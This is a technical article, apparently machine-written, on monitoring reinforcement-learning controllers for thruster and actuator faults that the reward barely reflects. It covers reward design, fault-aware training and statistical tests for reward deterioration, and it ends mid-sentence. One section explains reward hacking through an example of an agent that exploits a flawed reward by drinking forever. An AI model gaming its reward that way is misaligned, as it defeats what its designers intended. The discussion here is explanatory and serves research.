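# Monitoring reinforcement-learning controllers for faults that the reward does not show

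## What counts as off-nominal behaviour in a learned controller?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a machine, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical score (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself until the scores are high. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into control commands and is nearly always a neural network. These policies now steer walking robots, drones and small free-flying robots. On 27 May 2025 one flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues believe this was the first reinforcement-learning control of a free-flyer in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025).

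A high reward shows that a policy did its task well in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the thrusters, motors or joints will work properly once the machine is running. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which works alongside the controller and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Before building one, they have to decide what counts as wrong. In spaceflight, the usual term is "off-nominal", meaning outside the range expected when hardware and surroundings work as designed. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft, recommends designing for nominal and off-nominal behaviour together. This is hard with a learned controller because nobody has specified what the policy should command in each situation.

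### One control step

A floating platform is a rigid body that rides on a thin film of air over a very flat floor. It slides almost without friction, so laboratories use it to imitate spacecraft motion in two dimensions. In *DRIFT*, El-Hariry, Richard and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a real 5.32 kg platform with eight on-off thrusters.

In their control loop, motion-capture cameras track the platform's position and heading 200 times a second, and software calculates its velocities from successive positions. These values and the distance to the target make up the observation, a list of ten numbers. The policy turns the observation into eight on-or-off decisions, called the commanded action, at a rate limited to five times a second to protect the thruster valves. The valves release air, and the force that actually reaches the platform is the applied action.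 The cameras record the resulting motion, and the policy receives the next observation.

Commanded and applied actions differ even when nothing is broken. The eight thrusters share one pressure line, so a single open thruster pushes with 1 N, while two open thrusters push with 0.5 N each. On Astrobee, the policy commands a force and a torque, and a separate force allocation module converts them into fan commands. Neither robot's observation includes a measurement of the thrust delivered, so if a thruster or fan underperforms, the policy's input reflects this only through the resulting motion.

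### The decision process and the frozen policy

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (everything about the platform and its surroundings that matters for what happens next), a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no need for the earlier history. One run of the task, from start to finish or time limit, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training algorithms usually weight later rewards a little less:

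$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

El-Hariry and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99.

Training optimises a policy for high expected return. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) ran 4,096 simulated platforms in parallel for roughly 500 million steps. Their reward rises when the platform is close to the goal and facing the right way, and falls when it moves fast or strays towards the edge of the workspace. It has no term for thruster health.

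After training, the network's weights usually stay fixed. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, moved their policies from simulation to flying hardware "without modification". New observations still change the next command, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* when they separate execution from training, but the rule that produces the command stays the same. A broken thruster therefore changes the transition probabilities, $P$, but not the policy. The same command in the same state now has a different effect, while the policy still applies weights fitted to the simulator's transition probabilities.

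### Where trouble enters the loop

Trouble can enter at the sensor, the policy, the actuator or the environment. A sensor with a constant bias makes the policy correct an error that does not exist. A policy can issue a poor command for an observation it ought to handle, or issue a good one too late. For actuators, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez use a compact model in which thruster $i$ receives the command $u_i$ and delivers

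$$u_i^{\text{applied}} = s_i u_i + \delta_i.$$

A healthy thruster has $s_i = 1$ and $\delta_i = 0$. A partly blocked one has $s_i$ between 0 and 1, a dead one has $s_i = 0$, and a valve jammed open adds a constant uncommanded thrust $\delta_i$. The loss of effectiveness, $1 - s_i$, is the fraction of the commanded force that the thruster no longer delivers.

The floor of the Luxembourg laboratory where El-Hariry and colleagues worked slopes slightly, which pulls the platform steadily to one side. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, classes such an unknown outside input as a disturbance and defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation in a property of the system itself. NASA's draft also places faults inside the system, but defines them as causes of failures. The IFAC definition suits monitoring better because it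 allows a fault to exist before anything has failed.

It is often hard to tell from the outcome where a fault arose. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. It may have missed because the position estimate was stale, the grasp was unsuitable or the motion was late.

### A platform with a misfiring thruster

Suppose a 10 kg platform must reach a mark on the floor and stay within 5 cm of it. A fault that pushes it with a steady 0.01 N accelerates it by 0.001 m/s². Starting from rest and without correction, the platform would drift 5 cm in ten seconds.

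A thruster opposing the push fires 1 N pulses lasting 0.1 s. Each pulse changes the platform's velocity by 1 cm/s, and the push takes ten seconds to undo that change, so one pulse every ten seconds holds the platform in place. Between evenly spaced pulses, the platform coasts about 1.25 cm against the push and back.

The policy commands, on average, 1 N of thrust per metre of position error. It also brakes against velocity, but the braking averages out to zero while the platform holds its place. Countering the push takes an average thrust of 0.01 N, so the healthy platform sits, on average, 1 cm off the mark.

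In the fault case, half the commanded pulses fail at random. A missing pulse is one form of misfire, a term that also covers weak, late or uncommanded firings. In the formula above, $s$ is now either 1 or 0 for each pulse and averages 0.5. The push has not changed, so the platform still needs one real pulse every ten seconds. The policy therefore has to command one every five seconds, which it does once the average error has grown to 2 cm. It compensates without any information about the thruster, because more drift produces more thrust. A reward based on position error falls only slightly.

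### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

The misfiring platform's thruster is failing, but the platform is still within 5 cm of its mark, so whether the platform is failing depends on what "failing" means. Much of the confusion about monitoring comes from using one word for conditions that concern four different things: the state of the equipment, the resemblance between present data and training data, the result of an episode, and the states the machine passes through. The table gives an example of each condition occurring without the other three, assuming a safety limit of 5 cm/s on the platform's speed.

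| Condition | What it concerns | Platform example with nothing else wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The equipment or its software | Half the pulses fail, as they sometimes did in training. The platform holds at 2 cm. |
| Out-of-distribution condition | Likeness to the training data | The floor tilts and the push doubles to 0.02 N, stronger than any push in training. The platform holds at 2 cm. |
| Task failure | The result of the episode | Hardware and push are normal, but the policy never learned to settle from this starting point and stops 8 cm away. |
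| Safety violation | The states visited | The platform reaches its mark and holds it, but exceeds 5 cm/s on the way. |

The misfire and the tilted floor leave the platform at the same average offset, and in both cases the controller commands the same pulse every five seconds. A monitor can distinguish them only by how the platform moves right after each command.

Experiments support most of these distinctions. In simulations by Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, policies trained with thruster failures reached the goal in every episode with one failed thruster, however severe the failure. Their main policy settled on average 0.059 cm from the goal with a dead thruster and 0.055 cm with a healthy one. The dead thruster was a serious fault, but it did not cause task failure and was not out-of-distribution.

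Whether a fault is out-of-distribution depends on what the training covered, and unfamiliarity is evidently a poor guide to how much harm a condition does. El-Hariry and colleagues trained their policy with pushes of up to 0.25 N but no thruster failures. In simulation without disturbances, it spent 64% of the time within 5 cm of the target. A push of 0.4 N, well outside its training, lowered that to 52%. One failed thruster, equally new to the policy, lowered it to 32%, and two lowered it to 15%.

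A fault can also reduce the range of disturbances a controller can recover from without affecting a task that doesn't need the full range. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) includes a test in which the rotor thrust of a simulated drone differed from its nominal value by 10 to 20%, a change absent from training. The learned controller still recovered from considerable shoves, but from a much smaller range of them than at nominal thrust, a difference that would not have been noticeable in calm air.

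A task can fail without a fault. Robot arms often fail under ordinary conditions because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors add up, according to *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that assess their own competence. A failed task can also end safely. On its first attempt to dock at the station, Astrobee strayed further from its intended position than the team's limits allowed. Its software switched from the learned policy to the standard controller, which held the robot still, and a second attempt succeeded. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its own position but could not establish the cause, so it is unclear whether there was a fault.

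The remaining case is a safety violation with everything else in order, which can happen when engineers leave safety limits out of the reward. Dunlap and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated 12 kg spacecraft around another one and inspect 99 points on its surface. The reward counted inspected points and subtracted for fuel. The safety limits, which included a minimum separation and a top speed of 1 m/s along each axis, were listed separately and not used in training. A policy with perfect thrusters could inspect all 99 points and break the speed limit, and the reward would subtract only for fuel.

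### What a monitor receives and returns

One kind of runtime monitor uses the observations and commanded actions so far to score how far behaviour is from normal, and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for robot policies that work from camera images and written instructions. Other monitors return a verdict directly. The predictor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) returns 1 if it predicts that the task will fail and 0 otherwise. The monitors in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) check a written requirement and can also return an inconclusive verdict. IFAC's terminology classes all of this as monitoring, and acting on the alarm as supervision.

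Two error measures describe how good a monitor is. The false-alarm rate is how often it alarms when there is no fault, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold generally lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the detection delay.

Many authors score alarms by whether the task failed, not by whether a fault occurred, so published figures need careful reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a false positive as an alarm in an episode that ends in success, and *EqC* labels its episodes the same way. The reasoning is that an alarm in an unfamiliar scene that the robot is handling well leads to a needless human takeover, which is sensible for a robot arm under human supervision. On the platform, however, a correct alarm about the misfiring thruster would count as false, because the platform never leaves its 5 cm. An engineer would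 want that alarm because the next fault may have worse effects. The main policy of Castan and Olivarez-Mendez succeeded in every episode with one failed thruster, but in only 70.2% of episodes with four.

Detection times can mislead in a similar way. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure them from the start of the episode and average them over only the failed episodes in which the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor that caught just a tenth of all failures would look excellent on this average if it caught them early. They therefore also report the share of failures caught at a fixed false-positive rate, and a detection time means little without a figure like this.

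The period over which a false-alarm rate applies matters just as much. If a monitor checks the platform ten times a second, and each check independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a minute is 45%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore guarantees a limit on the chance of any alarm during a whole episode. Even a rate stated for the right period may not hold on new data. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots that follow written instructions, a learned failure detector set for 5% false alarms on validation data produced 26.5% in the evaluation.

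No choice of threshold can reveal the fault before a pulse fails, because until then the platform moves exactly as a healthy one would. The healthy platform fires about once every ten seconds, so if a fault begins at a random moment, the next pulse comes five seconds later on average. Each pulse then has an even chance of working, so the first failed pulse comes, on average, about 15 seconds after the fault begins.

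## Why can a policy earn a high reward while an actuator is failing?

When half of its pulses start to fail, the floating platform settles 2 cm from its target instead of 1 cm and still earns almost the same reward. This happens mostly because a good controller compensates for faults, but also because of what engineers include in the reward, how they simulate hardware and how they use the scores. It can happen even when the training has no mistakes and the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

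### The reward has no term for hardware

The reward used by Castan and Olivarez-Mendez has no term for thruster health, so a thruster affects the score only through the motion it produces. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) call such gaps missing attributes and list them among eight common problems with reward functions. A reward that leaves out an outcome gives the same score however that outcome turns out. In their example, a self-driving car whose reward ignores passenger comfort may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

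Designers have a sensible reason to leave thruster health out of the reward. Training compares actions and makes those that earned more reward more likely. If the simulator breaks a thruster at the start of an episode, a term that subtracts one point per step for the broken thruster does so whatever the policy does, so it doesn't help training distinguish better actions from worse ones.

A penalty for fuel use doesn't reveal the fault either. A pulse that fails to fire releases no gas, and the misfiring platform still needs one real pulse every ten seconds, so it uses as much gas as before. Only a penalty on commanded pulses would increase, and such penalties tend to be tiny. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) subtract 0.002 points for each decision with the engine on. At that rate,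 a platform that makes five decisions a second and doubles its commands from one to two every ten seconds would lose an extra 0.00004 points per decision.

### Simulated actuators work unless someone breaks them

A simulated thruster is a few lines of code that turn a command into a force. It works every time unless an engineer programs it to fail.

El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, trained policies to turn a small satellite using three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels that rotate the satellite in one direction by accelerating in the other. They simulated a failed wheel by setting its torque to zero whatever the policy commanded. One policy is for the healthy satellite, and nine others are each for a different combination of failed wheel and axis to be pointed at the target. The policy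 for the healthy satellite was trained with all three wheels working, so its reward is not evidence of how well it would perform with two. Something other than the reward also has to identify the failed wheel before the right replacement policy can take over.

A simulator lacks even the normal imperfections of a working machine until someone adds them. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, the drone's motors take time to change speed, with a time constant of 0.15 seconds, and its observations arrive about 20 milliseconds late. The learned policy could not be transferred to the real drone until the simulator included both effects. Without them, a policy could do well in simulation and still fail on a drone with no faults.

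Chowdhury and Joshi simulated more variation than most engineers would need for a healthy rocket. Thrust differs from its nominal value by up to 6%, tilt control differs by up to 10%, and commands can arrive up to a thirtieth of a second late. These variations are all within the tolerances of a working engine. None of the episodes includes an engine that has lost a fifth of its thrust, so running more episodes of the same kind would not show how the policy handles that fault.

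### An average can hide rare failures

Training algorithms maximise the average return over many episodes, and engineers often watch the same average to judge progress. Suppose a successful platform episode returns 400 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points because the starting positions differ. If one episode in 1,000 fails and returns 0 points, the average drops by 0.1%, to 399.6. Chance alone moves the average of 1,000 such episodes by about 0.6 points, so engineers would not notice the drop. The failed episode would have to return −3,600 points to lower the average by 1%.

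A test can also miss the failure altogether. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a test of 100 has a 90% chance.

All this depends on the failure staying rare. A simulator can break a thruster in one episode and repair it for the next. On a real platform, a worn valve stays worn, so a condition that made up a thousandth of the training can be present every time the machine runs.

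Chowdhury and Joshi trained a policy to land a simulated rocket that starts 1,000 to 1,500 distance units from its pad, in weather ranging from calm to severe. The average return stayed at around 9 to 10 points during the final stage of training. Chowdhury and Joshi write that success must be judged from a separate evaluation, "not from the reward curve alone". They ran 100,000 episodes, and 96,656 of the landings met their limits on position and speed.

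Under the reward formula, a typical successful landing earns a bonus of about 4.7 points, while a failed touchdown brings a penalty of between 1.5 and 5.1 points. If the rest of the episode scores the same, each failed touchdown lowers that episode's return by roughly 6 to 10 points. Failed touchdowns made up only 3.2% of the episodes, so they lowered the average return by just 0.2 to 0.3 points, and the return curve would have looked much the same for a policy that never failed.

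A success rate is an average too, so Chowdhury and Joshi break it down by weather. Success was close to 99% in mild and moderate conditions and 88% in the worst fifth of the severity scale. It was 68% in the strongest winds, which accounted for 3% of the episodes but more than a quarter of the failures. The wind may not be the only cause, since the simulator raised turbulence, sensor noise and command delays along with it. The evaluation also covers only one trained policy, so a second training run might give different results.

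The definition of success also left out the rocket's tilt at touchdown. One landing counted as successful with a tilt of 50.71 degrees. Five per cent of the successful landings tilted by more than 10.1 degrees, so with a 10-degree limit, at most about 92% of all episodes would have counted as successes. The reward did subtract points for tilt at touchdown, so in this respect it was more informative than the success rate.

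El Hariry and colleagues guarded against rare failures in their satellite study by plotting the worst pointing error at each moment across 10,000 episodes next to the average error. However, they chose which policies to keep by training ten versions of each and taking the one that had reached the highest reward.

### The reward often stops when training does

During training, the simulator computes the reward at every step because the algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights. A policy with fixed weights can run without a reward, and engineers often leave the reward out of the deployed software. El Hariry and colleagues rewrote their satellite policies in C and built them into the satellite's onboard software, where the control loop takes measurements and sends torque commands.

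Some rewards are very hard to compute outside a simulator. The drone's reward in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* includes a penalty for hard contact with the ground, calculated from the simulator's exact contact forces. Chowdhury and Joshi calculate their reward from the rocket's true position and speed, while the policy receives only noisy measurements. An engineer could approximate either reward in operation, but the policy was not trained to maximise that approximation.

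The platform is an easier case because cameras track its position, so software could score every step. But that score depends on the cameras' accuracy. If their calibration slips by 3 cm, the policy holds the platform 3 cm from where it should be, and the reward doesn't change because it uses the same wrong position.

### Feedback compensates for the fault

The misfiring thruster would be hard to notice even with perfect cameras and a reward computed at every step, because the policy corrects for it.

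Let $F$ be the steady push on the platform, $K$ the gain (the average thrust that the policy commands per metre of offset), $d$ the average offset from the mark, and $s$ the remaining effectiveness (the fraction of commanded thrust that the thruster delivers on average). The policy commands $Kd$ and the thruster delivers $sKd$. Over a long enough time the platform stays in the same place on average, so the delivered thrust must equal the push:

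$$sKd = F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{F}{sK}.$$

With $F = 0.01$ N and $K = 1$ N per metre, the offset $d = F/(sK)$ is 1 cm for $s = 1$ and 2 cm for $s = 0.5$. The average command, $Kd = F/s$, also doubles, from 0.01 N to 0.02 N, while the delivered thrust stays at 0.01 N. A reward based on position can reflect the change in offset but not the change in command.

How much the reward falls depends on its formula. The one published by Castan and Olivarez-Mendez is, for each step,

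$$r = e^{-d} + 0.25\,e^{-|\theta|} - 0.05\,v - 0.1\,\omega - 10\,e^{-(d_{\max} - d)},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the goal in metres, $\theta$ the heading error, $v$ the speed and $\omega$ the turning rate (both capped), and $d_{\max}$ the distance from the goal to the edge of the workspace. They give no value for $d_{\max}$, so the calculation below assumes 5 m. It also assumes that the platform points the right way and moves too slowly for the speed terms to matter. At 1 cm, the reward is

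$$0.9900 + 0.2500 - 0.0681 = 1.172,$$

and at 2 cm it is

$$0.9802 + 0.2500 - 0.0687 = 1.161.$$

Losing half the thrust therefore reduces the reward by 0.9%. The reduction would be 0.8% with an edge at 10 m and 2% with an edge at 3 m. The table shows the same calculation for larger losses of thrust.

| Thrust delivered | Average offset | Average command | Reward per step | Fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
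| 100% | 1 cm | 0.01 N | 1.172 | none |
| 50% | 2 cm | 0.02 N | 1.161 | 0.9% |
| 25% | 4 cm | 0.04 N | 1.141 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 5 cm | 0.05 N | 1.130 | 3.5% |

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez count an episode as a success if the platform stays within 5 cm of the goal for 50 consecutive steps. Offsets of 1 cm and 2 cm are well inside that limit. The average offset doesn't reach 5 cm until the thruster has lost 80% of its effectiveness, although random misfires would make the platform's offset vary around its average and occasionally cross the limit before then. Under this reward formula, a heading error of 2.5 degrees lowers the reward as much as losing half the thrust does.

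Other controllers could keep the fault from affecting the reward for position at all. Many industrial controllers add up past errors and keep increasing the command until the offset disappears, and a policy with memory could learn to do something similar. A platform with a weak thruster would then return to its mark and earn the same reward for its position as a healthy platform, although its average command would be twice as large.

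*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* shows how much the controller affects whether an observer notices a fault. Its test with altered rotor thrust also included a model-predictive controller, which plans its commands using a physical model of the drone. That model did not account for the altered thrust, and the controller failed after almost every push, while the learned policy recovered from many of them. Someone who watched only the landings would have suspected a fault much sooner with the model-predictive controller.

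A policy cannot compensate for every fault. If the thruster that opposes the push fails completely and no other thruster can replace it, $s$ is zero, no command will bring the platform back, and the reward falls as the platform drifts away. In the *DRIFT* experiments, where the policy had never trained with thruster failures, one failed thruster halved the time spent within 5 cm of the target. Such a fault would be easy to see in a position-based reward, though the reward would not show that the thruster was the cause.

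### A policy trained to absorb thruster faults

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tried to train a policy to cope with much worse faults without a fault sensor. Their algorithm trains two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic. The critic estimates the return the policy can expect from the present situation, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they turn out better than this estimate. Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use information that a real platform would not have. Their critic receives 16 extra numbers, the true values of $s$ and $\delta$ (the uncommanded thrust) for each of the eight thrusters.

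Giving the critic information about thruster damage makes the comparison between actual and predicted returns fairer. Suppose a thruster is dead and the policy does as well as possible without it. A critic without this information predicts a higher return, so the algorithm scores good actions as worse than expected. A critic with the information predicts a lower return, so the algorithm scores the same actions as good. Over many episodes, the policy learns behavior that works with damaged thrusters, even though it never receives the damage as an input.

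In each training episode, the simulator makes some thrusters weak, dead or stuck open. The maximum number of faulty thrusters rises from zero to four over the first 50 million steps. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez then tested each condition in 5,120 episodes for each of three training runs.

With four faulty thrusters, the main policy succeeded in 70.2% of episodes. A standard policy succeeded in only 4.8%, and an oracle policy, which receives the true state of every thruster while it runs, succeeded in 82.4%. The main policy has a small memory of past observations, but this mattered little. A version without memory, trained with the same informed critic, still succeeded in 66.4% of episodes. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that the ability to cope comes mainly from the fixed weights, and not from working out during the flight which thruster has failed. They also built a version that estimates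 the faults in a form an operator can read, but it succeeded 11 percentage points less often than the main policy.

These results suggest that the reward is a poor way to detect thruster faults. With a dead thruster, the main policy's average final distance from the goal was only 0.004 cm greater than with a healthy one. Under the reward formula above, that difference would lower the reward per step by about 0.004%, and the results of separate training runs differed by more. A thruster stuck fully open, which pushes the platform continuously, raised the average final distance to 0.107 cm, but this would still lower the reward by less than 0.05%.

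These figures describe the end of successful episodes. A platform with a dead thruster may take longer to arrive, which would lower its return. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez report success rates and final distances but no returns, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also worked entirely in simulation. On real hardware, measurement noise would probably hide the difference of a few thousandths of a centimetre.

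### A blind reward is not an exploited reward

The policy on the platform does what the designer wanted, and it earns a high reward while the thruster misfires because the reward depends little, if at all, on the state of the thruster. This is different from reward hacking, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) defines as the gaming of a misspecified reward by a learning agent. In reward hacking, the policy earns a high score through behaviour that the designer didn't want.

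*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of an exploited reward. The researchers asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent should be fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Food and water are in different corners. One participant ranked the agent's states by how good each seemed, and gave the agent 0.3 points for each step in which it was hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

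To distinguish the two problems, Knox and colleagues propose comparing the return of a run that shows the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The agent that drinks forever passes up food because drinking earns more reward, so its reward has a loophole. On the platform, a run with the misfire earns 1.161 points per step, and the same run with a healthy thruster earns 1.172. The reward ranks the two runs correctly, but the gap is too small to be useful.

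Engineers have a chance to catch a policy that exploits its reward before deployment, because the exploit can appear on perfect hardware from the first day. Some exploits appear only once the agent is capable enough. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found thresholds at which more capable agents abruptly changed their behaviour and did much worse on the true objective, and it proposes detectors for such policies. A thruster fault, however, can begin years after the policy has passed every test, without any change in the policy.

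### Would a better reward solve the problem?

A reward that is more sensitive to small position errors could make some faults much easier to see. In the formula of Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, the position term changes over a scale of 1 m, so a shift of 1 cm hardly affects it. With a scale of 1 cm, the same term would be $e^{-1} = 0.37$ for the healthy platform and $e^{-2} = 0.14$ for the misfiring one, a fall of 63%. This narrower term could not guide training on its own, because the platform starts each episode up to 3 m from the goal, where the term is practically zero. A designer could, however, add it to the broader one.

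The sharper reward term would measure position better, but it would not show why the position had changed. It would also fall by 63% on the tilted floor, which leaves the platform at 2 cm too. If the policy had learned to remove the offset, the term would not fall at all.

A designer could instead penalise every misfire directly. But a thruster can only misfire when the policy commands it to fire, so the policy could avoid every penalty by never using the thruster. If the penalty is large enough, the policy may learn to drift instead. The penalty would also require a measurement or estimate of the thrust delivered, which is readily available in the simulator. On a real platform, a monitor with the same measurement could compare it with the command and raise an alarm without involving the reward.

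People also find it hard to write good rewards even for simple tasks. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In the grid-world study, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to express the task, although the reward was only four numbers. Some rewards worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

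Published driving rewards have similar problems. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and found that seven of the nine rewards they could check gave the crash a higher score. If designers can get this comparison wrong, they could easily overlook missing hardware terms too.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenarios. Its method infers the possible true objectives from that reward and plans cautiously when a new scenario leaves the objective uncertain. The paper's tests suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects. The method would not help much with the misfire, because the designer clearly wanted the platform within 5 cm of its mark, and it is there.

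### Would adding faults to training solve it?

Training with a known disturbance often makes a policy much better at handling it. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, tested a drone-navigation policy that succeeded every time in its baseline conditions. Its success rate fell to 90% with a new type of obstacle and to 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%. Their slides do not give the number of flights behind these percentages.

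Thruster faults seem to be harder. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained four policies with memory on the full range of faults but gave their critics no information about them. With four faulty thrusters, the best of these policies succeeded in 4.0% of episodes. Merely including the faults was not enough, and the large gains came only with the informed critic. (The standard policy that scored 4.8% is less useful as evidence here, because the paper describes its training as free of failures in one place and as including them in another.)

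Training also covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate. In this study, a faulty thruster keeps the same values of $s$ and $\delta$ for the whole episode. With the example platform's thruster, however, each pulse either works fully or fails. Its average loss matches that of a thruster stuck at half strength, but the motion is more irregular, and success with one type doesn't guarantee success with the other. Timing also matters, as the main policy's success rate dropped from 70.2% to 64.7% when four thrusters failed partway through an episode.

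When fault training works, it makes faults harder to detect from the reward. The better a policy compensates, the less a fault changes the position, the success rate and the reward. This is a clear improvement in control, and there is no good argument for training a worse policy just to keep faults visible. But operators who rely on the reward may not learn of the first fault until several more have occurred.

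Knowing about the faults would help a great deal when four thrusters are dead. The main policy then succeeded in 52.2% of episodes, while the oracle, which was told which thrusters were dead, succeeded in 80.1%.

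## Can reward or value estimates serve as an alarm during operation?

When half its thruster pulses fail, the floating platform loses 0.9% of its reward per step. This loss is too small to notice in a single episode, but averaging over many episodes can reveal it, because the loss recurs in every episode while chance variations tend to cancel out. Monitoring the reward also doesn't require a model of the thrusters or a list of possible faults, and it won't cause alarms over unusual behavior that doesn't affect the task.

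The main drawback is that detection is slow. If a healthy episode returns 400 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the misfire lowers the return by about 3.6 points per episode. Averaging over 280 episodes would make this loss clear, because the standard deviation of the average is 1.2 points. But each episode takes just over a minute, so the thruster would be faulty for more than five hours of operation before then.

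### Giving steady rewards more weight

An engineer could avoid much of this wait by tracking the reward from holding position separately, because differences in starting position affect it much less than they affect the reward from the approach. Suppose the approach reward has a standard deviation of 20 points, the holding reward has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the misfire lowers the holding reward by 3 points. The average holding reward over four episodes has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the misfire would lower it by three standard deviations.

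Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general test for policies that no longer change. The test starts with a reference set of rewards from every step of many episodes, recorded while the system was working normally. They use these rewards to calculate the average reward at each step and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which shows how much the reward at each step varies between episodes and how closely the rewards at different steps rise and fall together.

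Many standard statistical tests assume that samples are independent and come from the same distribution, but rewards within an episode are far from meeting this assumption. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot, the reward's variance changed throughout the 1,000 steps, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. An engineer could treat each episode's return as one sample, but this discards the differences between steps and delays any alarm until the episode ends.

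Greenberg and Mannor instead calculate a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where $X$ is the list of observed rewards and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this formula divides each one by its variance before adding them up. On the platform, the holding part would get 100 times the weight of the approach. If the rewards are correlated, the inverse matrix also adjusts for the overlap between them. The test raises an alarm when $s$ is too low.

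If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the fault lowers all of them equally, the test detects the fault at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm probability. Without the normal distribution, it is still at least as good as comparing average rewards, provided it covers enough episodes. A second version, for faults that affect only part of an episode, weights the deviations from the reference averages in the same way and then adds up only the lowest 90% of them.

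### Keeping false alarms under control

The test is applied many times per episode, and each time it could raise a false alarm. To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial healthy run. Keeping the episodes whole preserves the correlations within them. They apply every test to the artificial run and keep the most extreme result. After repeating this many times, they choose a threshold that only 5% of the artificial runs cross.

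For HalfCheetah, the 5% limit on false alarms covers a run of 50 episodes. Each episode has 40 test points, and each point uses two windows of past data, one of 5 episodes and one of 50, for a total of 4,000 tests. For the other two systems, a pendulum and a simulated walking person called Humanoid, the limit covers a run of 30 episodes, or roughly one false alarm in every 600 episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor ran each test 100 times under each condition. When nothing had changed, the false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%. They then increased the reward's penalty for large forces. The weighted tests detected this every time in all three systems, usually within a few episodes. Three standard tests did very poorly, and one based on the average reward missed the change in the pendulum even when the penalty had tripled.

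This result is less relevant to hardware faults than it looks, because a higher control cost changes the scoring formula but not the machine. A frozen policy therefore moves exactly as before. The experiment closest to an actuator fault added random noise to the pendulum's commands, and the weighted tests also detected this noise every time. Other experiments changed gravity, mass or the length of a limb, but none weakened or disabled an actuator.

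The weighting can also make a test worse. In the pendulum, the variance of the reward differed between steps by a factor of up to 100,000, so a few steps dominated the weighted sum. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted tests did badly. A mixed test, which runs a weighted test alongside two standard ones, gave reasonable results in every scenario and seems the safest choice when the fault is unknown.

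Small losses still take several episodes to detect. In HalfCheetah, the 5-episode window was enough to detect a 30% rise in control cost quickly, but a 10% rise required the 50-episode window. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly wearing valve, but not for a robot about to dock. Collecting the reference set also takes time. HalfCheetah needed about 300 episodes to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and running that many on the platform with healthy thrusters would take nearly six hours. Simulated episodes would be a poor substitute, because an unmodelled slope in the real floor could shift the reward and cause alarms from the first day.

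### Using a critic to react sooner

A critic can make the consequences of a fault visible before they have reduced the reward. The temporal-difference error compares two successive values of $V(s)$, the critic's estimate of the return from state $s$:

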